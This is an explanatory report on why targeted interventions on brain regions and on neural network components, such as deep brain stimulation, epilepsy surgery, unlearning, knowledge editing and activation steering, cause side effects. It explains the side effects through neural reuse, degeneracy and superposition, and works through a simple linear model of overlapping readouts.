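# Side Effects of Targeted Interventions on Reused Brain Regions and Neural Network Components

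## What are reuse, degeneracy and a targeted intervention?

A targeted intervention changes one part of a brain or artificial neural network in order to alter one function without affecting the others. Neurosurgeons perform these interventions on patients, and machine-learning researchers perform them on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In both fields, the interventions often affect other functions too, and sometimes the function they were meant to remove remains.

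Parkinson's disease slows and stiffens movement. In advanced cases, surgeons can implant electrodes that continuously stimulate the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. This eases movement symptoms but tends to lower verbal fluency. *Speech, voice, and language outcomes following deep brain stimulation* (2024) explains that clinicians measure fluency by asking a patient for as many words as possible in a fixed time, either from a category such as animals or beginning with a given letter. In *N-of-1 tissue activation modeling reveals regional subthalamic stimulation predicting verbal fluency decline* (2026), an analysis of 40 patients, scores on both versions of the test fell after surgery.

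In the companion case, *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to make language models forget hazardous biology and techniques for attacking computers. They measured that knowledge with multiple-choice questions, then trained Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion adjustable numbers, further to remove it. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The model kept its knowledge of college biology but also lost its knowledge of introductory virology and ordinary computer security.

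An intervention's target is the function it is meant to change, and a collateral effect, or side effect, is any change it causes in another function. In this report, a "component" is any brain region or piece of a neural network that someone can intervene on.

### Intervening on a brain

A lesion is the permanent destruction or removal of brain tissue, by injury or surgery. In the best-known surgical case, surgeons removed much of the inner temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus, from the patient H.M. to treat his epilepsy. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) recounts that H.M. then had a severe inability to form new memories, from which researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring them. Although the tissue loss is permanent, patients with brain damage sometimes regain part of a lost ability over months or years.

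Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through implanted electrodes to change the activity of nearby nerve cells without removing them. A clinician can adjust the current or switch it off, so the stimulation is reversible, but the operation as a whole may not be, because the electrode passes through tissue as it is inserted. *Animal fluency in people with Parkinson's disease* (2025) cites a comparison in which patients produced no more words with the stimulator off than with it on.

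### What there is to change in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. A transformer's weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed from one text to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and the particular text it is reading. Changing the weights therefore affects every later use of the model, while changing the activations affects only the current run.

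Each token starts out as a list of numbers, its embedding, and this list passes through a stack of layers. Two kinds of component add to it on the way. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Neurons each respond to some pattern in the list and add a fixed vector of their own, scaled by how strongly they respond. The running total is the residual stream. McCormick (2025), in a tutorial on the subject, points out that the entire process is additive:

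final vector = input embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all neurons

A last matrix turns this final vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, according to notes from the Bau Lab, a research group that studies the insides of neural networks. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract one head's output or add an extra vector at a chosen layer. But the later layers take the altered sum as input, so their outputs can change too.

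Two measures of performance recur in this field. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training lowers its average. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given the earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, divide a model's perplexity on a text after unlearning by its perplexity before. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a higher ratio means the model predicts the text less well than before. They treat this ratio as only a proxy, because perplexity can rise without much loss on practical tasks, or hold steady while a model's answers get worse.

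### Intervening on a network

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, such as who holds a public office. Many editing methods alter a small set of weights in one or a few layers. Like McCormick, they treat neurons as "neural memories" that add stored content when the right pattern appears. A developer who kept a copy of the old weights can restore the model exactly.

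Unlearning also changes the weights, but through further training, and its target is a whole body of knowledge or an ability. The developer supplies a forget set, whose knowledge should go, and usually a retain set, on which performance should hold. Li and colleagues minimise a sum of two terms,

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss,

where α sets how much preservation counts against removal. The usual reason for doing this is cost, since retraining a large model from scratch without the unwanted text is rarely practical. A saved copy of the weights reverses unlearning too. So, sometimes, can an outsider: Li and colleagues concede that their method does not stop people from retraining the hazardous knowledge into a model whose weights are public.

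Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers often compute the vector by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt. Li and colleagues used such a difference in their unlearning method. They subtracted the activations on a prompt that describes the model as an expert on a topic from those on a prompt that describes it as a novice, then trained the model so that its activations on hazardous text moved in the resulting direction. Ordinary steering involves no training, so the intervention ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.

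### Reuse

Reuse means that one component contributes to several functions. *Neural reuse* (Anderson, 2010) uses the term for a family of theories that evolution and development regularly put existing brain circuits to new uses, often without losing the old ones. The rival idea is that each region belongs to one large domain, such as vision or language. Broca's area, a part of the frontal lobe that textbooks have long tied to language, is also active when people prepare movements, recognise or imitate actions, and imagine a human body in motion. Anderson reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in eleven domains and found that a typical region of the cortex was active during tasks from nine of those domains.

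That figure depends partly on how finely the brain is divided. Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2013), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, report a later count in which 78 large regions were active in an average of nine domains. When the brain was divided into 1,054 small regions, those with enough data were still active in an average of five. Some of the drop may reflect thinner data, since each small region had about ten experiments and each large one about 95.

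A more basic weakness of brain imaging is that a region can be active during a task that does not need it. Stimulation gives better evidence. Anderson and Penner-Wilger argue that people's awareness of their own fingers and their grasp of number share a circuit, and they cite experiments in which magnetic or direct electrical stimulation of the cortex disrupted both. Because of this reuse, a surgeon who interfered with the circuit to change one ability would probably disturb the other.

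Some neurons in artificial networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of ResNet50, an image classifier, in which one neuron responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and another responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. This may not be what Anderson meant by reuse. On Anderson's account, a region performs one low-level operation that many tasks can employ, and it is hard to think of an operation that lipstick and wild boars would both require. The difference matters less for side effects, because silencing the neuron disturbs any later computation that relies on it, regardless of why it does.

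One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others. Three features in a plane, for instance, can at best point 120 degrees apart, and a unit vector along any of them then has a component of −½ along each of the other two. Anthropic's *Toy models of superposition* (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that they represent features this way when the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. Overlapping features then seldom occur together, but the overlap still causes "interference" between them, which the network has to filter out.

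*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. In superposition, a network has more features than neurons, so some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But a network with enough neurons for all its features can also have polysemantic neurons, because its features may lie along directions that span several neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* favours this second explanation, and compares it to describing the same point in different coordinates. If it is correct, removing one feature is easier, because the right direction can cleanly isolate a feature that is merely rotated, whereas in superposition every direction carries a little of other features.

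### Degeneracy

Degeneracy is the reverse of reuse, in that structurally different components can each produce the same function. The term does not imply decay. According to *Multistability and metastability* (2012), Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy occurs throughout biology, from the genetic code to social communication. The genetic code is a simple example. Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska note in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (2025) that it has 64 three-letter "words" for only 20 amino acids. Four of those words, UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG, stand for serine, so a mutation in the last letter of any of them leaves the protein unchanged.

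Degenerate components give the same output in some conditions and different outputs in others. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) reserves "redundancy" for interchangeable parts, which succeed and fail together. It cites two circuits from a crab's stomach that behaved alike at baseline and under one disturbance but differently under another. So nobody can tell degeneracy from redundancy by watching a system under normal conditions. An intervention that disables one redundant part will probably disable the other too, but it may leave a degenerate alternative intact.

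The idea of degeneracy in the human brain became popular partly because it explained why lesion studies kept failing to find a single region for a given task. Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, observed that if two neural systems are each sufficient for a task, damage to either one may leave performance intact, and a study of patients would then miss both. Imaging healthy people does not solve the problem, because both systems may be active at once. They proposed alternating between the two methods, including scanning patients who can still do the task after damage.

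Such alternatives may exist within one brain or only in different brains, a distinction that Noppeney and colleagues (2004) draw in *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions*. De Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, give examples of both. As an example of degeneracy between people, native speakers of Chinese and of English did simple arithmetic equally well on the same Arabic numerals, with markedly different patterns of brain activity. They also cite evidence that a single person can have several neural routes for reading braille. Only degeneracy within a person protects a patient. If one person relies on system A and another on system B, a surgeon who removes A from the first has still removed the function.

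The same caution applies to neural networks. One well-studied job of attention heads is induction. If a text contains a pair of tokens and the first appears again, an induction head helps the model predict the second. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four copies of a small language model whose training differed only in its random starting point. The copies developed very similar overall structures but used different heads for induction. This shows that different heads can do the job, but it doesn't establish that any one copy has a spare set. Testing that requires disabling heads within a single model.

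### Why the two matter in opposite ways

Reuse predicts collateral effects because changing a component that serves both the target and something else puts both at risk. But collateral effects don't prove reuse, and neither of the opening cases shows that reuse was the cause. The cause of the fluency decline is still unclear, according to *Declining verbal fluency after DBS in Parkinson's disease* (2026), and damage from inserting the electrodes is one possible cause. The loss of virology knowledge may be partly due to the retain set, the text used to specify what the model should keep. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text, which they acknowledge could not specify exactly which knowledge to keep.

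If the targeted function is degenerate, it may survive the intervention. Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, give the example of a person who can lift a cup with either hand, so an injury to one hand does not stop them from lifting it. Each alternative must be sufficient on its own. A function that needs five regions working together is not degenerate just because it involves many components, and it is fragile because losing any one of them can stop it.

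Most real systems probably contain both reuse and degeneracy, and the combination can be worse than either alone. Suppose components A and B can each produce the target, and A also supports a useful function that no other component can support. Removing A then destroys the useful function but not the target. An observer who looked only at the target would conclude that A had nothing to do with it. To eliminate the target, the intervener also has to disable B, which may have other uses.

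## Why does changing a shared part change more than its target?

An intervention can alter functions other than its target in three ways. It may also reach neighbouring components (spread), the intended component may serve other functions (reuse), or that component may pass its altered output to components the intervention didn't directly change (a downstream effect). A more precise tool can eliminate spread, but it only sometimes helps with reuse and does little about downstream effects.

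### Three causes of collateral effects

Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus could produce side effects in all three ways. Current can leak past the edge of the nucleus into nearby fibres. The nucleus takes part in cognition and emotion as well as movement. It also sends signals to other structures, so stimulating it changes their input even when no current reaches them.

Spread happens because the intervention is delivered imprecisely, and it would disappear if a surgeon could confine the current perfectly. Overwriting one neuron's output in a language model doesn't have this problem, because software can change a single number and leave the rest as they were. Unlearning is less exact because further training adjusts whichever weights lower the loss, including many that the developer had no particular reason to change.

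When a component is reused, targeting it more precisely doesn't prevent side effects, because other functions depend on that same component. Showing that a component is reused requires an intervention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, includes this requirement in its definition of a polysemantic neuron. The neuron must respond strongly to two concepts, and changing those responses must alter the model's behaviour towards both. This is stricter than the test that the lipstick-and-boar neuron passed, which measured only responses.

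A more precise intervention can still help if a shared part's functions are separable at a finer scale. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that a concept typically occupies its own range of a polysemantic neuron's activation values. Its method, NeuronLens, therefore changes the neuron's output only when the activation falls within the target concept's range. This interfered with other concepts less than masking the whole neuron did, though it cannot separate two concepts whose ranges coincide. The equivalent in a brain would be a shared region with separate populations of cells for different functions. Some of the reuse Anderson reported may be of this kind, since smaller regions were active in fewer domains.

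Downstream effects travel along the system's connections, so making the original change more precise doesn't prevent them. A second intervention can help by holding the receiving component at its old value. In a neural network, a researcher can record that component's activation during a normal run and restore it during the altered run. If the side effect disappears, it passed through that component. Surgeons have no comparable way to hold one region of a patient's brain constant while they change another.

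Reuse and downstream effects overlap. If a function normally depends on a signal from the changed component, that component was already contributing to the function, so either description fits. An effect is most clearly downstream when the receiving component can work without the signal but malfunctions when the signal is abnormal.

### Overlap between two functions

A simple linear model shows how large the side effects of reuse should be. Suppose that a vector of activations *h* holds a network's current state, and that function *i* depends on *h* through a fixed vector *r*ᵢ, its readout. The strength of the function is the dot product *r*ᵢ·*h*, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If someone adds a vector *v* to the activations, the new strength is

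*r*ᵢ·(*h* + *v*) = *r*ᵢ·*h* + *r*ᵢ·*v*,

so the function changes by *r*ᵢ·*v*. It stays the same only if *v* is at right angles to its readout.

If a target's readout *t* and another function's readout *u* both have length 1, their dot product is *c*, the cosine of the angle between them. This is 0 when the readouts are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. The shortest push that raises the target by 1 is *t* itself, and it changes the other function by *c*. If *c* is 0.6, the side effect is 60% as large as the intended effect.

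A push at right angles to *u* avoids this:

*v* = (*t* − *c* *u*) / (1 − *c*²).

If the readouts for two functions have unit length and the cosine between them is *c*, a push can raise the target by 1 without changing the other function, but it must be 1/√(1 − *c*²) times as large as a direct push along the target's readout. That is 1.25 times as large at a cosine of 0.6, about 3.2 times at 0.95, and about 7.1 times at 0.99. When the cosine is 1, the readouts are identical, and no push can change one function without changing the other.

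Two neurons are enough to illustrate the case of 0.6. Let *t* = (1, 0) and *u* = (0.6, 0.8), so the target depends only on the first neuron and the other function depends on both. Raising the first neuron by 1 changes both functions. Raising it by 1 while lowering the second neuron by 0.75 changes only the target, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. Reusing a neuron therefore makes a side effect unavoidable only if nothing else can be changed to compensate.

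The compensation has its own side effect. Suppose a third function has the readout (0, 1), so it depends only on the second neuron. The direct push does not change this function, but the push that protects the second function lowers it by 0.75.

### Many functions at once

When there are many functions to protect, a clean push *v* must be at right angles to all of their readouts but not to the target's. Such a push exists unless the target's readout is a weighted sum of the protected ones. If *t* = *a*₁*r*₁ + *a*₂*r*₂ + …, then any push that leaves every protected function unchanged also leaves the target unchanged, because *t*·*v* is a weighted sum of zeros. In the example, the readouts (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) span the plane, so every other readout in the plane is a weighted sum of them. If both are protected, no push can change another target without changing at least one of them.

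The size of the clean push rises steeply before that point. If readouts point in random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions, 3,000 protected functions account on average for three quarters of the squared length of the target's readout. The clean push must then be about 1/√(1 − 0.75) = 2 times as large as the direct one. With 3,960 protected functions it must be about ten times as large, and with 4,000 no clean push exists. Real readouts are unlikely to be random. Those of closely related functions probably point in similar directions, in which case a few functions closely related to the target could account for most of its readout.

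Superposition makes the problem worse because the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Changing one feature without affecting any others is then probably impossible, so researchers have to choose which side effects to accept.

### The least damaging change

One way to choose is to give each protected function a weight *w*ᵢ for how much it matters and add up the squared side effects:

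damage = *w*₁(*r*₁·*v*)² + *w*₂(*r*₂·*v*)² + … = *v*ᵀ*Wv*.

Here *W* is the weighting matrix, the sum of all the terms *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ*r*ᵢᵀ. The task is to make the damage as small as possible while still raising the target by 1, so that *t*·*v* = 1. The standard method, with a Lagrange multiplier λ, is to set the gradient of *v*ᵀ*Wv* − 2λ(*t*·*v* − 1) to zero. This gives *Wv* = λ*t*, and hence *v* = λ*W*⁻¹*t*. Substituting that into *t*·*v* = 1 fixes λ, and the result is

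*v*\* = *W*⁻¹*t* / (*t*ᵀ*W*⁻¹*t*), with damage 1/(*t*ᵀ*W*⁻¹*t*).

Multiplying by *W*⁻¹ shrinks the push along directions where it would disturb the protected readouts a lot and stretches it along directions where it would disturb them less. The inverse exists exactly when the protected readouts span the whole space. If they don't, some directions have no effect on the protected readouts, and a push can change the target without disturbing them as long as the target's readout has some component along those directions.

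In the two-neuron example, the formula gives a compromise when both protected functions are weighted equally. Each push in the table raises the target by 1.

| Push | Change in function with readout (0.6, 0.8) | Change in function with readout (0, 1) | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the direct push | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| (1, −0.75), clean for one function | 0 | −0.75 | 0.56 |
| (1, −0.29), least damage | 0.37 | −0.29 | 0.22 |

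The least damaging push harms both functions a little. If the first function mattered ten times as much as the second, the best push would be about (1, −0.65), which would change the first by only 0.08 and the second by −0.65. How much weight to give each function is a judgement about which abilities are worth keeping, and it can't be derived mathematically.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, use the same measure of damage to choose how to steer a language model. They fix how closely the new activation must align with the target direction and keep its length the same, because changing the length can degrade performance. These two requirements confine the new activation to a curved surface, like a line of latitude on a globe. There is generally no simple formula like the one above for the least damaging point on this surface, so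 their algorithm moves along it in small steps towards lower damage. If changes in every direction do equal damage, the best solution is to rotate the activation straight towards the target. They argue that existing steering methods implicitly assume that the damage is equal.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's readouts from which to build *W*, so Nguyen and colleagues average *hh*ᵀ over the model's activations on a sample of reference text. This penalizes pushes in directions along which activations are often large. It's a sensible proxy, but an ability that the reference text rarely exercises adds little to the average and so gets little protection, however important it is. Directions along which activations are usually small also get little protection, even though later layers may be very sensitive to them. Some knowledge-editing methods choose their weight changes with a related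 formula.

### Surgical and fat-handed interventions

Philosophers of science have a stricter idea of a surgical intervention than surgeons do. They use it to define causation: roughly, *X* causes *Y* if a surgical change to *X* would change *Y*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions, due to James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, for an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y*:

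- The intervention alone determines the value of *X*.
- It does not affect *Y* by any route that bypasses *X*.
- Nothing that causes the intervention affects *Y* by such a route either.
- It leaves the other causes of *Y* unchanged, except any that lie on the path through *X*.

Giving patients a drug breaks the second condition if they recover because they expect to. Spread also breaks it, since current that leaks into a neighbouring structure can change a patient's speech without acting through the intended one. Reuse and downstream effects do not break it, because they occur through the part the surgeon meant to change. A perfectly surgical intervention in Woodward's sense can therefore have any number of side effects, but the changed part must have caused them.

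It may be physically impossible to change a target without directly affecting anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the moon's gravity, which causes the tides. Any real process that altered the moon's pull, such as moving another massive object close to it, might well disturb the tides directly. Woodward argues that the causal claim still makes sense, because we can use physics to predict what would happen if only the moon's pull changed. That is enough for working out what causes what, but surgeons need a method they can carry out.

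A fat-handed intervention changes too much at once. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter define it as one that influences its ultimate effect along two or more causal paths. In machine learning, *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) uses the term for any intervention that targets more than one variable, a definition that would include most unlearning.

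Some fat-handedness is unavoidable. Baumgartner and Gebharter give the example of the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. The folding consists of a release of potassium ions, a drop in pressure inside certain cells and a collapse of their tissue. Nothing can make the leaf fold without changing at least one of these, because the behaviour of a whole cannot change unless the behaviour of some part does. By the same reasoning, nobody can remove a model's knowledge of virology without changing some of the weights or activations that produce it. The side effects depend on which ones are changed and what else uses them.

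Feedback is another obstacle. According to *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, when variables influence each other, it is not always possible for each to have its own intervention. Brain regions are often connected in both directions, whereas information within a single pass through a transformer flows only from earlier layers to later ones.

### Causal specificity

Philosophers of biology also distinguish two senses in which a cause can be specific. In the first sense, a cause is specific if it has only one effect. Pounding an almond into paste changes its colour, but it is a poor way to study colour because it changes so much else. In the second sense, a cause is specific if it gives fine control over an effect, as a volume dial does and an on/off switch does not. Activation steering can be specific in the second sense but not the first, since someone can smoothly adjust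 the strength of the added vector even when it changes several behaviours.

Changing several parts together can be more specific than changing any one of them. In the two-neuron example, changing either neuron by itself also affected things other than the target, but changing both in the right proportion affected only the target.

### Nearly separate parts

Whether a part can change alone also depends on how strongly it interacts with the others. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Its subsystems behave almost independently over short periods and affect one another over long ones, but only through their overall behaviour. Simon's example was heat in a building, which evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms.

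The length of time matters because small effects can accumulate. Suppose a heater holds one room 10 degrees above the starting temperature of the room next door, and the gap between them shrinks by 1% each minute. The second room warms by 0.1 degrees after one minute and by about 6.3 degrees after 100 minutes. Similarly, a doctor who tests a patient just after switching on a stimulator could miss effects that build up over months.

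Changing one part of a nearly decomposable system can still have side effects, because parts that are almost independent of each other can each serve many functions. If a part were used for a dozen tasks, changing it would disturb all twelve, even if the other parts stayed the same.

Explaining a system as a mechanism usually assumes modularity, meaning that someone could disrupt one causal relationship in the system without disrupting the others. In *Mechanistic Explanation*, Woodward agrees with the philosopher John Dupré that many biological systems plausibly do not fit this kind of explanation well.

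### Where the linear model breaks down

In the linear model, doubling a push doubles every side effect, but biological and artificial neurons often have thresholds. Suppose a later neuron with a current input of 0.3 outputs nothing until its input exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. A push that adds 0.6 raises the input to 0.9, so the output stays at 0. Doubling the push raises the input to 1.5 and the output to 0.5. The linear model's predictions are therefore least reliable for the large pushes needed to separate closely overlapping functions.

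There is some evidence of this behaviour in language models. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) examined neurons connected to hundreds of features. Masking some of these "super-neurons" affected the output less than masking neurons connected to fewer features, but amplifying them often had a far greater effect. If amplifying a neuron means multiplying its activation by a constant, the neurons in a linear model would rank in the same order on both tests.

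Nonlinearity also means that the same change to one variable can have different effects depending on the values of the others, so an intervention that is harmless on one set of test questions may do damage on another. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that nonlinearity is a problem for near-decomposability too. A weak link between two subsystems can have a large effect if it pushes one of them past a threshold.

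The model also assumes that the intervener can push in any direction, which is roughly true of a researcher with full access to a network's activations. An electrode affects many nearby cells together, so it may be unable to push in a direction that would change only the target. If the clinician can only choose how strongly to push along one fixed direction, turning down the current in a linear system reduces benefit and harm in the same proportion. This changes if the effects have thresholds. When the current needed to ease a patient's tremor is lower than the current that disturbs speech, the clinician can set the stimulator between the two.

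## What else is lost when brain tissue is removed or silenced?

In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on H.M., whose seizures had left him unable to work, even on heavy medication. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, call the operation "frankly experimental". Recordings had not revealed a single place where the seizures began, so Scoville removed the inner surface of both temporal lobes, which was known to be prone to seizures, as far as 8 cm back from the tips. This probably destroyed the front two thirds of the hippocampus and the strip of cortex beside it, along with the amygdala and the uncus in front of them.

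H.M.'s seizures were much less severe for a year and then returned in a less disabling form. But he could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of Brenda Milner, the psychologist who tested him, he did not remember having eaten. He had also lost some memories from the three years before the operation. He scored 67 on a memory scale, although his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before surgery. His personality, reasoning and perception seemed intact, and he could hold a three-digit number in mind for several minutes if nothing distracted him. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he could also still learn new motor skills. Spread can't explain the memory loss, since Scoville removed the tissue he meant to remove, and H.M. needed that tissue for memory, whatever part it played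 in his seizures.

Few researchers at the time expected memory to depend so heavily on one part of the brain. *A little history goes a long way* traces this partly to Karl Lashley's view that the amount of cortex lost mattered more than its location. Milner's tests of nine other patients counted against that view. The eight patients, including H.M., who had lost part of the hippocampus on both sides all had some memory impairment. I.S., who had lost only the uncus and amygdala, had an excellent memory. E.G. had the longest removal, at 9 cm, but only on the right side. Her memory was poor for a few weeks but normal when Milner tested her 16 months later. However, Scoville had always removed the uncus and amygdala along with the hippocampus, so these cases could not establish that losing the hippocampus alone would impair memory.

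Most of these patients had severe psychosis. Their operations grew out of attempts to get the benefits of a frontal lobotomy without its side effects. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* reports that one of them, M.B., had an 8 cm removal in December 1952, more than eight months before H.M.'s operation. It left her with the same kind of amnesia, but her emotional state was so disturbed that nobody recognised the amnesia at the time. If someone had tested her memory in those months, Scoville might never have performed the same operation on H.M.

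### Open and laser surgery for epilepsy

Surgeons treating temporal lobe epilepsy now usually operate on only one side of the brain. In an open resection, they remove the hippocampus and amygdala, often with several centimetres of cortex from the front of the temporal lobe. In laser ablation, they insert an optical fibre through the back of the head and destroy both structures with heat, while a scanner tracks the temperature. Stavrogianni, Poprelka and colleagues (2025), in *Neuropsychological outcomes comparing traditional surgical approaches and laser interstitial thermal therapy*, pooled 34 studies to estimate how often patients got worse at naming objects and remembering verbal and visual material. The table gives the percentage who declined, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

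| Ability and side of surgery | Open resection | Laser ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Naming, left | 43% (27–61%), 351 patients | 9% (3–22%), 68 patients |
| Naming, right | 5% (0–52%), 183 patients | 8% (2–28%), 39 patients |
| Verbal memory, left | 36% (28–45%), 856 patients | 29% (9–62%), 96 patients |
| Verbal memory, right | 14% (10–20%), 808 patients | 3% (0–49%), 81 patients |
| Visual memory, left | 16% (10–27%), 454 patients | 15% (2–62%), 41 patients |
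| Visual memory, right | 16% (8–29%), 410 patients | 19% (3–61%), 26 patients |

Both operations destroy the hippocampus and amygdala, but only open surgery also removes or cuts through much of the tissue around them. A loss that is common after open surgery and rare after laser surgery probably comes from damage to that surrounding tissue. Naming after left-sided surgery fits this pattern well. A loss that is about equally common after both more likely comes from damage to the hippocampus or amygdala, and left-sided verbal memory might be an example. The difference between 36% and 29% was not statistically significant, but the two rates may still differ, because the interval for laser surgery is so wide that the true risk could be a quarter of the open-surgery rate or nearly twice as high.

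Laser treatment also seems to stop seizures slightly less often, according to earlier meta-analyses cited by Stavrogianni and colleagues, perhaps because a smaller ablation can leave some seizure-producing tissue in place. Across the studies they analyzed themselves, naming tended to decline more where more patients became seizure-free, a borderline significant association (p = 0.051). The laser's advantage for naming remained after they adjusted for seizure freedom, so it probably isn't just the result of a less effective operation.

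A direct comparison of laser and open surgery had a different result for memory. Drane, Willie and colleagues (2021), in *Superior Verbal Memory Outcome After Stereotactic Laser Amygdalohippocampotomy*, followed 40 patients who had laser surgery and 40 who had open surgery for about a year. They tested verbal memory with a list of 15 words, which patients heard five times and had to recall again after half an hour. Among patients treated on the side dominant for language, usually the left, 9 of 19 declined after open surgery and 2 of 19 after laser surgery. The 2025 meta-analysis includes these patients and a 2017 study by Greenway and colleagues. It counts all nine of that study's left-sided laser patients as having declined. Such different results help explain why the pooled estimate is so uncertain.

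Drane and colleagues conclude that verbal memory depends on much more than the hippocampus. Their best evidence is from patients whose hippocampus was already shrunken and scarred. Removing it should have harmed their memory relatively little, yet 8 of 10 declined after open surgery on the language-dominant side, compared with 2 of 14 after laser surgery. (This count uses a looser threshold for decline than the one above.) But the groups were small and not randomized. Patients at Emory University could choose their operation, and most chose the laser. Medtronic, which makes the laser system, funded some of the research and paid two authors as consultants, though it had no part in the design or analysis.

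Open surgery can also spare most of the outer temporal cortex. *Neurocognitive and Seizure Outcomes of Selective Amygdalohippocampectomy versus Anterior Temporal Lobectomy* (Mansouri, Fallah and colleagues, 2014) compared this selective operation with the standard one in 54 patients and found no advantage for memory, only a statistically weak trend towards better naming. The memory loss could come from removing the hippocampus, from removing the cortex beside it, or from cutting through nerve fibres on the way in. The selective operation still does all three, while the laser largely avoids the last two. The case that naming loss comes from tissue outside the target is much stronger.

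Surgery can also improve an ability. After right-sided operations of either kind, naming improved in 27% of patients, although the intervals are again very wide. Fewer seizures may let the rest of the brain work better. A patient's score after surgery therefore reflects both the harm from losing tissue and any benefit from having fewer seizures, and it can stay the same because the two offset each other.

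### Damage to hubs

Some places in the brain may serve so many functions that even a small injury there is costly. David Warren and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 30 patients who had lasting brain damage from strokes and other injuries. Researchers disagree about what makes a region a hub, as the University of Iowa's *Research may help inform prognosis and rehabilitation efforts* (2014) explains. One view counts a region's connections. Warren's team argued that a region can have many connections just because it belongs to a large network, and looked instead for regions whose activity is correlated with that of several networks. A standard measure of this is the participation coefficient:

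participation coefficient = 1 − Σ (share of the region's connections that go to network *s*)²

A region connected to only one network scores 0, while a region whose connections are split evenly among four networks scores 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75.

Nineteen of the patients had damage centred on one of six hubs of this kind. The other eleven had damage of similar size in one of two regions that count as hubs only by their number of connections. On average, the first group was significantly impaired in all nine areas of function tested, from perception and memory to movement and emotion, and the second group in three. Eighteen of the 19 had trouble with everyday tasks such as holding a job, compared with fewer than half of the others, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Damage to brain ‘hubs’ causes extensive impairment* (2014). Warren, Denburg and colleagues (2017), in *Brain network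 theory can predict whether neuropsychological outcomes will differ*, asked neuropsychologists to predict each patient's deficits from the location of the damage. The first group's actual deficits were more severe and more widespread than predicted.

With only two comparison sites, something peculiar to either could account for part of the difference. A larger study, *Cognitive impairment after focal brain lesions* (2021), examined groups of 402 and 102 patients and found that damage to densely connected white matter, the fibres that link regions, predicted general impairment better than damage to grey-matter regions with high participation coefficients. If this is right, many broad deficits may result from cutting the connections between regions, and relatively few from destroying a region that many functions reuse.

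### When silencing a region disturbs another

Downstream effects can also make a region look necessary for a skill that doesn't depend on it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The same laboratory had previously found that rats could still do this 5 to 10 days after losing motor cortex. The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences nerve cells, into a much smaller part of motor cortex in five trained rats. This severely disrupted the rats' timing and paw movements. Yet when the researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, it performed as well as before ten days later. Stimulating motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, even though the same stimulation caused no visible movement in rats at rest.

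To find out why, they turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. A small area called Nif sends signals to HVC, which is thought to control the timing of song. Birds that lost Nif on both sides sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without HVC. Injecting the drug slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the babbling was unlikely to result from the drug spreading to HVC.

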